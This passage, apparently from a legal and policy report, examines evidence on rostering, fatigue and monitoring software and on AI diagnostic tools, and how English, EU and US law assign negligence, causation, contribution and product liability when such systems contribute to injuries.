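HSE withdrew its index from its website in June 2021 because the spreadsheet ran on an old version of Excel and did too little to help users understand its limits. More seriously, HSE said some employers had misused the index to justify work patterns that clearly needed changing. Anyone who still has a copy may use it if they have the necessary expertise.

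Thresholds cause much of the trouble. A 2008 survey found that most British rail companies kept fatigue scores below 30 to 35 for day shifts and 40 to 45 for night shifts. Those figures describe what companies were achieving at the time, and HSE says they do not represent good practice. Yet Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, uses 35 and 45 as the scores above which managers of rostered staff must write a fatigue management plan (*Stay Alert, Stay Safe*, 2021). It has also built the index into its rostering software. It instructs planners to get scores as low as reasonably practicable, not just below the limit (*How to use the Fatigue and Risk Index Tool in Click Roster*, 2021), but a planner could easily stop once a roster scores 34.

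The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the rail regulator, neither requires nor endorses these tools. In *Benefits and limitations of fatigue risk assessment tools*, it accepts that they are useful for comparing two rosters or finding the worst shift in one. It warns against treating the result as "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory", because the same tiredness is far more dangerous in some jobs than in others. Reviews of the models, including one by Australia's aviation regulator in 2014, also concluded that these should be only one part of managing fatigue. The New South Wales rail regulator, ITSR, had already warned in *Use of bio mathematical models in managing risks of human fatigue* (2010) that group averages should not be the sole basis for decisions about individual workers.

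Investigators can also misuse fatigue scores. *Fatigue* (Basacik, 2018), a presentation for the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, quotes an incident report that relied on a fatigue index to conclude that the driver should not have been fatigued. The report treated a probability for a group as a fact about one person.

In a recent RSSB survey, 47% of British rail workers who responded said they struggled to stay awake on the job at least weekly, up from 34% in 2018. Yet fewer than 0.1% of recorded safety events list fatigue as a cause. If investigators seldom record fatigue, it is hard to test the models by checking whether shifts with high fatigue scores have more fatigue-related accidents.

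### Electronic loggers in American trucks

American truck drivers may generally drive for no more than 11 hours after ten hours off duty. They used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. From December 2017 the federal government required most long-distance trucks to carry electronic loggers, and strict enforcement began in April 2018. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

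In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested that prediction with inspection records and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared changes at small carriers, many of which had to install loggers under the mandate, with changes at large carriers, which were much more likely to have them already.

Drivers obeyed the limits on hours much more often. The worst violations fell by about 36% soon after the mandate and by more than 50% under strict enforcement, according to the researchers' article in MH&L News, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*. Crashes did not fall. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that crashes rose 11.6% among drivers who own and operate a single truck and 9% among carriers with 2 to 20 trucks. Inspectors also recorded more unsafe driving, such as speeding, with a larger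 increase among small carriers than large ones (FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* quotes Scott on the rise in speeding tickets).

The researchers explain this with an idea from criminology called offence displacement, which holds that people may switch to another kind of rule-breaking when one becomes harder. Many truck drivers are paid by the mile. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles by driving for 12 hours at 55 miles an hour and recording only 11 hours. With a logger he has to stop after 11 hours, but he is still paid by the mile, so he must average 60 miles an hour to earn the same.

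The data cover only about six months of strict enforcement, and drivers and customers may have adapted later. Small carriers also differ from large ones in ways that could have affected their crash rates in 2018. The evidence that the mandate failed to reduce crashes quickly is stronger than the evidence that it caused the extra ones. A separate comparison of road deaths before and after the mandate also found no reduction and a possible increase. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the US government cannot confirm that the mandate improved safety.

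How managers use monitoring data may matter as much as the device. Walton College's *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* describes interviews with 25 managers about vehicle safety systems. Managers who used the systems for coaching reported better driving, but badly integrated systems could lead drivers to avoid them or become less vigilant. The findings are managers' impressions, with some follow-up from drivers, and the study did not count crashes.

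### Unstable schedules in shops and restaurants

A shop's scheduling software can cut a shift when it forecasts a quiet afternoon, or schedule someone to close the shop at night and open it the next morning. The sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett have surveyed service workers across the United States and linked such schedules to poor sleep and distress. But people with unstable schedules may differ from other workers in many ways, so a change in the law offered a better test.

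In July 2017 Seattle began requiring large retail and food service employers to give two weeks' notice of schedules and to pay extra for late changes. For the city's official evaluation, *Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance*, Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021) compared changes among Seattle workers with changes among similar workers in cities without such a law. The published study drew on 1,942 surveys from Seattle and 15,747 from elsewhere, according to Equitable Growth's *New study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. On-call shifts fell by 7 percentage points, and shifts with less than ten hours' rest between closing and opening also became less common.

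Under a law limiting work schedules, workers reported sleeping better, feeling happier and having fewer money problems, but the law had no effect on psychological distress (*Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*). CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's research review service, notes that the study was not an experiment and relied on workers' own reports (CLEAR's *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*). The study did not measure injuries. Because it tested a legal limit that applied however employers wrote their schedules, it also does not show whether software produces worse schedules than a manager with a spreadsheet.

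### Hours, injuries and hospital rosters

Other research does link working hours to harm. In 2005, Allard Dembe and colleagues reported that, among about 10,800 Americans they followed, jobs with overtime had a 61% higher injury rate than jobs without it. In 2004, Ann Rogers and colleagues reported that 393 American hospital nurses who kept logbooks were about three times as likely to make an error on shifts of 12.5 hours or more. Both findings are associations, and the nurses reported their own errors.

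Two trials of doctors' rosters give stronger evidence, but their results conflict. In 2004 Christopher Landrigan's team found that trainee doctors in a Boston hospital's intensive care units made 36% more serious errors on a traditional roster, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on one with shorter shifts. In 2020 a larger team he led reported that serious errors rose from 79 to 97 per 1,000 patient-days when six children's intensive care units made a similar change. Doctors on the new roster each looked after more patients, and the increase disappeared once the researchers allowed for that.

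A hospital that buys rostering software could repeat that mistake. People who write medical rosters generally aim to satisfy working-time rules and fit in leave requests, and they have few tools to help them judge fatigue. If a program removed every long shift but spread the same patients among fewer doctors, the roster would look safer but might not be.

### Which uses have reduced harm?

None of these studies shows that rostering or fatigue software has reduced injuries. The clearest improvement came in Seattle, where workers slept better after a law restricted how employers could change their schedules. An employer could build the same limits into its scheduling software. Electronic logging devices in trucks improved compliance with limits on driving hours, but at small carriers they probably shifted some of the danger from long hours to fast driving.

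Fatigue models are useful for comparing rosters, and the HSE index draws on laboratory tests and data on workers' sleep. But this evidence does not show that employers who lowered their scores had fewer accidents. AI rostering is newer and has less evidence. No published study appears to have compared injuries or patient harm before and after an employer introduced it, so developers' claims that their programs produce safer rosters remain untested.

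## How can a safety study prove that a system caused an injury?

Studies of warehouses, couriers and rosters compare groups of people, but a negligence claim concerns one person. The claimant must prove that the defendant breached a duty and that the breach caused her injury. Group figures help a good deal in proving breach but much less in proving causation.

If a picker strains her shoulder in a warehouse where software sets the pace, a study linking fast computer-paced work to strains helps her show that the injury was foreseeable, at least if her employer knew of the study or should have. If the study also compared different targets, it may show that a safer one was available. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Rodger said that epidemiology, the study of how disease and injury are distributed in populations, can bear on whether a defendant should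 have taken a precaution. The employer's own research, such as Amazon's Project Soteria, is even better evidence.

### From a group's injury rate to one worker's shoulder

In England a claimant must normally show on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that she would have escaped the injury but for the breach. She gets full damages if the probability is 51% and nothing if it is 49%. Lord Brown gave the example of a worker who loses a finger after his employer failed to supply protective gloves. If there was a 60% chance that he would have worn them, he gets full damages.

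The rule can be harsh on patients. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the joint would have failed even with prompt treatment, and awarded damages for the lost 25%. The House of Lords overturned the award. The man whose tumour a program missed would face the same problem if his cancer would probably have spread anyway.

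For the picker, the natural starting point is relative risk (RR), the exposed group's injury rate divided by the unexposed group's. If the groups are alike in every other way, the share of injuries among exposed workers that are due to the exposure is:

(RR − 1) / RR

If warehouses that use the software have 6.0 injuries per 100 workers a year and similar warehouses without it have 3.5, the relative risk is 6.0 / 3.5, or 1.71. The share of injuries attributable to the software is 0.71 / 1.71, or about 42%. Among 1,000 workers at warehouses with the software, there would be 60 injuries a year, 25 more than the 35 there would have been without it.

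These figures don't show which 25 of the 60 workers would have been unhurt without the software. Each has a 42% chance of being one of them, so the figures alone can't meet the "more likely than not" test for any worker. If all 60 sue with no other evidence, all 60 lose, although the software injured 25 of them. Burtch and colleagues found a ratio of 1.77 for minor injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses, which gives a share of 44% and also falls short.

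### Why some courts look for a doubled risk

The share reaches 50% when the relative risk is exactly 2, so any higher relative risk seems to satisfy the civil standard of proof. A federal court in California reasoned this way in *Cook v United States* (1982), a case about a nerve disorder that some people developed after swine flu vaccination. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes the court as saying that a relative risk above 2 was enough to meet the claimant's burden of proof. In 1994 the first edition of the reference manual on science for American federal judges gave the same threshold. Schachtman Law reports that defence lawyers quickly adopted it, but they argued that a doubled risk was necessary, whereas *Cook* had treated it as sufficient.

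In *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v Havner* (1997), parents blamed a drug taken in pregnancy for their child's limb defect. The Supreme Court of Texas saw a rational link between a doubled risk and the civil standard of proof, but said that a relative risk of 2.0 was not a "litmus test", because a study shows only an association and may be biased.

English judges had begun to use the test too. In *Novartis Grimsby v Cookson* (2007), a dye worker who smoked had developed bladder cancer. He won because his exposure to chemicals at work had more than doubled the risk from smoking.

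### What the doubling test leaves out

First, a study may make the wrong comparison for a lawsuit. The 42% comes from comparing warehouses with and without the software, but using the software is not in itself careless. The picker's complaint is that the target was excessive. If the same software with a reasonable target would have produced 5.0 injuries per 100 workers, the breach accounts for only 10 of the 60 injuries, or 17%.

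An average can also hide large differences between kinds of injury. The table splits the invented figures for 1,000 workers by type of injury, with a pattern like that in robotic warehouses, where strains rise and some other injuries fall.

| Type of injury | Without the software | With the software | Relative risk | Share due to the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprains and strains | 15 | 45 | 3.0 | 67% |
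| All other injuries | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | None on these figures |
| All injuries | 35 | 60 | 1.71 | 42% |

The picker with the strained shoulder now passes the test, unlike a colleague with a cut hand. The employer can narrow the group too. If the picker is 58 and has strained the same shoulder before, the employer will ask for figures on workers of her age and history, and there may be no study with enough of them to provide those figures.

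Small numbers make the estimate uncertain even for the whole group. If the comparison warehouses also had 1,000 workers, chance alone would give the relative risk a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.6. The share of injuries due to the software could then be anywhere from about a tenth to about three-fifths.

The test also makes liability change abruptly at the threshold. At 6.0 injuries per 100 workers, the employer pays nobody. If the rate were 7.2, the relative risk would be 2.06 and all 72 injured workers would recover, including the 35 who would have been hurt anyway. An employer just below the threshold has little financial reason to slow the pace, and one just above it pays for about twice the harm it caused.

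### The Supreme Court's caution

Enid Costello worked mainly in the office of a factory that made steel drums, and died in 2006 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Her employer had negligently exposed her to small amounts of asbestos dust as she moved around the site. Like everyone, she also breathed a little asbestos from the general air. The trial judge found that the factory had raised her risk of the disease by 18%, from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, and dismissed the claim because the risk had not doubled. By the formula, the chance that the factory caused her illness was about 15%.

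Her daughter still won in the UK Supreme Court, because the judges applied a special rule for mesothelioma. They did not have to decide whether a doubled risk proves causation in other cases, but several discussed the question and disagreed about the answer.

Lord Phillips accepted the logic of the test and thought judges could use it in some cases with competing causes, if the data were really sound, but he called a relative risk just over 2 a "tenuous basis" for a finding. Lord Rodger objected on principle. He thought that because statistics describe a population, a claimant with no other evidence had not proved what happened to her. The judges discussed an American example about a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. If an unseen taxi knocks somebody down, there may be a 75% chance that it was blue, but a court would want more evidence, such as a fresh dent in a blue taxi, before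 making its owner pay.

Lady Hale agreed with Lord Rodger that doubling the risk was not the right test, because risk concerns the future, while causation concerns what has already happened. But she doubted that judges could ignore good statistics when they already rely on their own hunches about what is probable. Lord Mance hoped that statistics alone would prove a claim only "in the rarest of cases", and Lord Dyson left the question open.

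The picker should therefore combine the study with evidence about herself. Lord Rodger's example was a patient who develops a condition immediately after taking a drug that studies have strongly linked to it. The picker could show that the pain began in the week her target rose, that it eased when she was on leave, that she had no earlier shoulder trouble, and that her job involved the movement known to cause this injury. Lord Dyson thought that claimants in ordinary injury cases would almost always have some evidence of this kind. Such evidence is harder to find for a courier who skids on a wet road, because couriers with generous deadlines also skid.

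### Contributing to an injury, or only to the risk

English law relaxes the but-for test in two situations. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker developed a lung disease from silica dust, only some of which was in the air because of his employer's breach. All the dust had contributed to the disease, so the employer was liable if the dust from the breach had made a material contribution, meaning more than a negligible one.

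This suits a shoulder injury that develops over thousands of reaches. The picker would have to prove only that the excessive part of the pace added materially to the harm, not that a reasonable pace would have prevented the injury. However, courts now usually divide the damages when the severity of a condition depends on the amount of exposure. If the excess pace caused a third of the harm, she might get a third of the money.

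The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on AI harms describes material contribution more narrowly. In Mishcon de Reya's summary, it applies when several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The drafters see no reason in principle why it should not apply to AI. Suppose the developer carelessly shortened the breaks, the warehouse set the target too high, and an outside contractor put the shelves out of easy reach. If any two of these mistakes would have strained the picker's shoulder but one alone would not, no single mistake was necessary or sufficient. Under a non-delegable duty, her employer might be liable for all three if the developer and the contractor were its delegates, so she might not have to separate their effects. She would still have to prove that the mistakes injured her.

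The second exception, which helped Mrs Costello's daughter, comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had exposed the same workers to asbestos, and scientists could not show whose fibres had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held each employer liable because it had materially increased the risk. If the rule had covered strains, all 60 workers in the example could have claimed.

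Mandagere reports that the Legal Statement suggests a court might take a similar approach because AI is a "black box". This seems unlikely for most injuries at work. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Brown warned that "the law tampers with the 'but for' test of causation at its peril", and said that claimants without mesothelioma should expect little flexibility. In the picker's case, we also know what target the software set. The uncertainty is about what happened in her shoulder, not how the software works.

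The argument fits the missed tumour better. If the developer tested its program carelessly, the patient has to show that better testing would have prevented this particular miss, and perhaps nobody can explain why the program made it. But experts can often experiment with software in ways they cannot with a dead patient's cells. According to Mills & Reeve, the Statement envisages experts changing the prompts given to an AI system to see how its output changes. An expert could similarly run the patient's scan through a properly tested version of the diagnostic program, provided somebody kept the scan and the version of the program that read it.

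### Missing records and the deployer's logs

A defendant should not benefit from failing to keep records that it ought to have kept. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a seaman's claim for hearing loss was difficult to prove because his employer had never measured the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach of duty has made a claim difficult to prove, a judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically.

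The Legal Statement applies this to AI, and Mandagere gives two examples: a developer that should have made its system record certain inputs, and a professional who should have written down why a particular output was reliable. If a warehouse had a duty to record its pickers' rates and breaks and deleted the records, a judge could accept a picker's own account of working without a break.

The principle applies only if the defendant had a duty to keep the record, and the claimant still needs some evidence for the judge to view benevolently. It helps fill gaps in the facts, such as how fast she was working, but even a complete record of her pace would not show whether that pace could injure a healthy shoulder.

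When the logs do exist, they can show her own exposure in detail, down to the number of reaches in the hour before the pain began. They can also provide a better comparison than a published study, because her employer could compare injury rates at different speeds in the same building. Logs can also prove what an employer knew. If the forklift driver's rostering program had flagged 40 short rest breaks in the month before his accident, and a manager had dismissed every alert, his employer could hardly say that the danger was unforeseeable.

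An alert that nobody opened also damages the employer's defence, because negligence depends on what a reasonable employer would have known, and a reasonable employer reads its safety alerts. But a log is not conclusive. The jury in *Dean v Uber* heard that the company's algorithm had rated the trip as risky and still found Uber not negligent. Logs can also help the deployer, for instance by showing that the picker had worked well below her target for months.

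Strains can also take years to develop, longer than many records are kept. Once the logging duty in Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, deployers will have to keep logs for at least six months. A worker who first sees a lawyer a year after her shoulder fails may find that the most useful logs have been lawfully deleted, so early requests to preserve the data matter.

### Offences that need only a risk

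A prosecutor can often avoid the problem of the 25 unidentifiable workers by proving a risk instead of an injury. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in a London museum's cooling towers. The museum was charged under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the provision later used against Octel. It argued that the prosecution had to prove that bacteria had escaped into the air where the public could inhale them. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the Act refers to "risks", which the court took to mean the possibility of danger. The prosecution therefore did not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill or even inhaled the bacteria.

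The House of Lords treated an employer's duty to its own employees in much the same way in *R v Chargot* (2008), but said the risk must be material, not trivial. Once the prosecution has proved the risk, section 40 of the Act requires the employer to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable.

The study would then be far more useful to a prosecutor than it was to the picker. An injury rate of 6.0 rather than 3.5 is evidence that the target exposed all 1,000 workers to a greater risk, and the prosecutor does not have to identify which of them it injured. But the evidence must concern the work in question. Washington State's cases against Amazon failed partly because the judge saw no substantial link between the high injury rates and particular jobs. English prosecutors must also prove the risk beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the picker faces.

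The fine goes to the state, not to her. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1968, she could use the conviction in her own claim as evidence that the employer had breached its duty. She would still need the evidence about her own shoulder to prove that the breach had injured her.

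## What can a deployer pass to others, and what must it still do itself?

Once the picker has proved that her employer's carelessness strained her shoulder, the court orders the employer to pay her. The employer can seek to recover that money from its suppliers and insurers. Like the landowner's indemnity in *Dalton v Angus*, a developer's promise to pay for its program's errors gives the deployer someone to claim from but does not affect the injured person's claim.

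### Indemnity and contribution

A deployer's first option is an indemnity from the developer. It can cover any harm the program causes, even if nobody at the developer was careless, but English courts expect clear words before they read it as covering the deployer's own carelessness.

A&O Shearman reports that the Legal Statement expects contracts to be the main way that businesses supplying and using AI share liability. But many suppliers cap what they will pay. The firm describes the companies between the makers of general-purpose models and the final customers as a "squeezed middle". For example, a hospital may want protection from a company that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's model, but the company may be unable to get the same protection from its own supplier.

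Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. It wants the law to place responsibility on whoever can best prevent the harm.

An English hospital that has paid a patient can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, even if it has no indemnity. The court decides what share is just and equitable, given each party's responsibility, and can order the developer to reimburse the whole sum. The hospital normally has two years from the judgment or settlement to claim.

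A developer that took care is usually not liable to the patient, so a hospital that had to pay for a program's error when no one was at fault could recover the money only under an indemnity. The hospital would also struggle to recover from the maker of the underlying model, because the drafters think that maker is unlikely to owe a duty of care over uses it could not foresee. They think the developer of the diagnostic tool is more likely to owe one if it has issued updates to deal with safety risks. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin warn that, even then, the developer's contract with the hospital may limit or rule out a contribution claim.

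### Who pays when the contract has a cap?

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic program misses a tumour and the patient's damages are £1,000,000. The developer carelessly failed to test the program on the hospital's type of scanner, and the hospital carelessly ignored early signs of trouble. The hospital pays the patient in full and claims a contribution from the developer. The court puts 70% of the fault on the developer, but their contract caps the developer's total liability to the hospital at £100,000.

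The cap reduces what the hospital recovers from £700,000 to £100,000. The hospital therefore bears £900,000, three times the £300,000 that matches its share of the fault. The table also shows how changing other facts would affect these amounts.

| Situation | Patient receives | Hospital bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | £1,000,000 | £300,000 | £700,000 |
| Cap of £100,000 | £1,000,000 | £900,000 | £100,000 |
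| Developer insolvent and uninsured | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Indemnity for all harm, with no cap | £1,000,000 | £0 | £1,000,000 |
| Patient sues the developer, which claims 30% from the hospital | £1,000,000 | £300,000 | £700,000 |

The last row assumes that the contract does not require the hospital to reimburse the developer for more than its share. The cap does not limit the patient's claim against the developer, because the patient never agreed to it. If the developer is insolvent but insured, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 may let the hospital claim directly from the insurer, within the limits of the policy.

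The hospital could also challenge the cap. Its better argument would be that the cap was part of the developer's standard terms and was unreasonable. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also prevents a business from limiting its liability for negligently causing death or injury, but in *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987) the Court of Appeal held that this rule protects victims and does not stop two businesses from agreeing which of them will bear the cost.

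That argument succeeded in *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), which also involved a £100,000 cap. The company's software overstated the local population, so the council set its tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The trial judge held the cap unreasonable, partly because the company had £50 million of insurance, and the Court of Appeal agreed. A hospital that had negotiated its contract with legal advice would find it harder to win, because English judges are reluctant to rewrite bargains between businesses of similar strength.

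### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

An insurer can pay the hospital's share, but only if the policy covers the claim. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI", where a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes losses from decisions made with AI. The insurer and the hospital may then discover only after an injury that they disagree about coverage.

Some insurers now expressly exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, in general liability policies from January 2026. These would probably affect a hospital chatbot but not a program that only sorts scans or sets picking targets. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies such as professional liability, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. A clinic with that wording in its malpractice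 policy could lose its cover because a radiologist had consulted an AI program.

British employers have less reason to worry about claims by their own employees. The law requires most of them to carry at least £5 million of insurance against such claims, so an employer whose policy excluded injuries caused by software would probably be breaking it. Any business buying insurance must also give the insurer a fair account of its risks. If a warehouse did not mention its pacing program, the insurer could reduce or refuse a payment.

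Insurance does not usually cover criminal fines, so a deployer convicted under safety law has to pay its fine itself.

### Does software count as a product?

A product liability claim belongs to the injured person, who must prove that a product was defective but not that anyone was careless. It can also help the deployer, because the 1978 Act covers any kind of legal liability. If the developer is strictly liable to the patient, the hospital can seek a contribution even if the developer took every care.

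In Britain the claim is made under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which applies to goods. According to Mills & Reeve, the Legal Statement takes the view that software supplied on its own or as an online service will usually fall outside the Act. Clyde & Co suggests that a radiology machine with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot used by a doctor might not. In the *St Albans* case, Sir Iain Glidewell thought that a disk containing a program was goods but the program itself was not. On that approach, a patient's rights could depend on whether the hospital bought the software inside a scanner or used it online, even though the same error would do the same harm.

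American courts have no settled answer either. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026), the law professor Mindy Duffourc notes that courts in two states reached opposite conclusions about the same gambling app. She also argues that AI is hard to fit into the usual test for a defect, because a court must assess how the product behaves as well as its fixed condition.

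### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 defines software as a product, however the customer gets it. According to LexBlog, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date, while the older rules continue to apply to earlier products. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

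An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer does not comply.
- A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
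- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can benefit from a presumption, which the developer may rebut.
- A developer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it still controls the software, for example through updates.
- A contract cannot exclude or limit the developer's liability to the injured person.

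A wrong result does not by itself prove a defect. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a developer could argue that nobody can expect a tool to find every tumour. Unless national law removes the defence, the developer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The man whose tumour a carefully built program missed might therefore lose under the directive too.

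A deployer can also take on the manufacturer's liability, as anyone does who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available or puts it into service. A hospital could become liable this way if it retrained a diagnostic program on its own scans without the developer's involvement.

### Reform in England

The directive does not apply in England, but reform is under way. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, described the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI, in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). It opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. Its provisional proposals, in *Product liability*, would treat software and AI systems as products even when customers download them. Courts could presume a defect in exceptionally difficult cases, and people whose injuries take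 years to appear would have up to 25 years to claim.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to legislate, so a patient harmed in the meantime will normally have to rely on the existing Act or on negligence. Sheridan (2026), in *Tightening the net*, suggests that a separate government consultation on product safety could lead to a new strict liability claim for people harmed by unsafe products.

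### What the deployer must do itself

None of these arrangements protects a deployer from being found careless or from being prosecuted. The Legal Statement gives the fullest account of what English courts are likely to expect, though its examples mostly concern professionals. It lists failures such as using a system without checking it properly, understanding it, testing it for the task or overseeing its output.

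The first step is choosing the system. Mandagere reports that a court will often ask whether the professional took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. New products and untested suppliers need more checking. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that using a medical device that lacks regulatory approval may be strong evidence of negligence. She notes that the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI, 20 of them legally necessary.

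A hospital cannot rely on the developer's test results alone, because the patients in those tests may differ from its own. Berz cites research in which AI models of a kind widely used in hospitals failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. If a hospital learns that a program works less well for a particular group, she thinks its doctors may also have to tell patients in that group.

Staff need to know what an output means. Berz gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, then among 1,000 women the test flags 9 of the 10 with cancer and about 89 of the 990 without it. A flagged woman therefore has only about a 9% chance of having cancer, but a doctor who mistakes the test's detection rate for this chance might tell her it is 90%.

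After launch, the deployer has to collect results and act on them. If a tool missed 4 tumours in every 100 during testing and then misses 9 of the next 100, a result that bad would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. A careful hospital would investigate, and would have decided beforehand what result would make it suspend the tool. A warehouse can monitor strains and pick rates in the same way.

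Good records protect both sides. Clyde & Co advises clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Berz contrasts *Keefe*, in which the employer should have measured the noise, with *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), in which the judge refused to draw a conclusion against the defendant from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Poor records may therefore count against a deployer, but they will not always do so.

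The deployer must also be able to stop the system. Its contract with the supplier should allow it to suspend the system, see the logs and learn of updates before they take effect. It also needs staff who can do the work without the system. A hospital that has let its radiologists go cannot switch off a failing system without leaving scans unread, and a court could treat the unread scans as a foreseeable result of how the hospital organised its care.

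### Can it be negligent to ignore the machine?

A deployer cannot avoid all these risks by refusing to use AI. The Legal Statement gives the examples of a radiologist who fails to use an effective and affordable tool, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a very large set of similar transactions, and a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider AI for reviewing large volumes of documents.

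Berz thinks a tool's better average performance is not enough to create a duty to use it. A program that beats the average doctor may not beat the particular doctor in the case, and even a program with a good average may do worse for kinds of patients who were rare in the training data. In her view, a duty arises only if the tool has regulatory approval, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge its limits. A doctor who then decides against using it should be able to give a specific reason, such as that the patient was unlike those the tool was built for. A general feeling of unease would not be enough.

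Her argument about individual doctors is less convincing for hospitals. A doctor treats one patient at a time, but a hospital buys equipment for thousands of patients and all its doctors, so it has to consider average results. A hospital could therefore be careless for not buying a tool even if none of its doctors was careless in working without one.

Once a tool is in use, Berz would not treat a doctor as negligent merely for disagreeing with it. The doctor should consider a confident recommendation from an endorsed system, be able to understand the clinical reasons for it, and record why if they reject it. Following the program can also be careless, for example when its result conflicts with the patient's symptoms. If the danger is grave and the program gives no understandable reason, Berz thinks the doctor may have to investigate further. For serious disagreements, Berz suggests a second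 medical opinion.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Many deployers rely on a person to approve the program's output, but experiments give reason to doubt that this is enough on its own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
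|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Even the most experienced group gave the correct grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The grades are ratings of how suspicious an image looks, so a wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer. Wrong suggestions were also much more common than they should be in a working hospital.

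Explanations may not protect doctors from a model's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding images that showed which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on did not significantly help, even though some of the images pointed to irrelevant areas. This weakens Berz's argument that a doctor's duty to follow a program should depend on such explanations.

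General training may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those whose language model advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small and could not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

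Human review can also make a good program's results worse. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. So a reviewer may help least where the program is strongest, partly because she overrides correct answers.

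Better-designed arrangements of people and AI have worked. Berz reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combined answers from people and AI systems were more accurate than answers from either alone, because the two made different mistakes. In a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 105,000 women, Hernström, Lång and colleagues (2025) used an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each scan. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The researchers tested the whole arrangement against the usual one, which deployers that add a sign-off to their software have seldom done.

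A sign-off is therefore weak evidence of reasonable care if it is the deployer's only precaution. It also doesn't move liability away from the deployer. If a radiologist carelessly approves a wrong result, the hospital that employs her is vicariously liable. If she had only 20 seconds for each scan, the patient can also argue that the hospital's own system of work was negligent.

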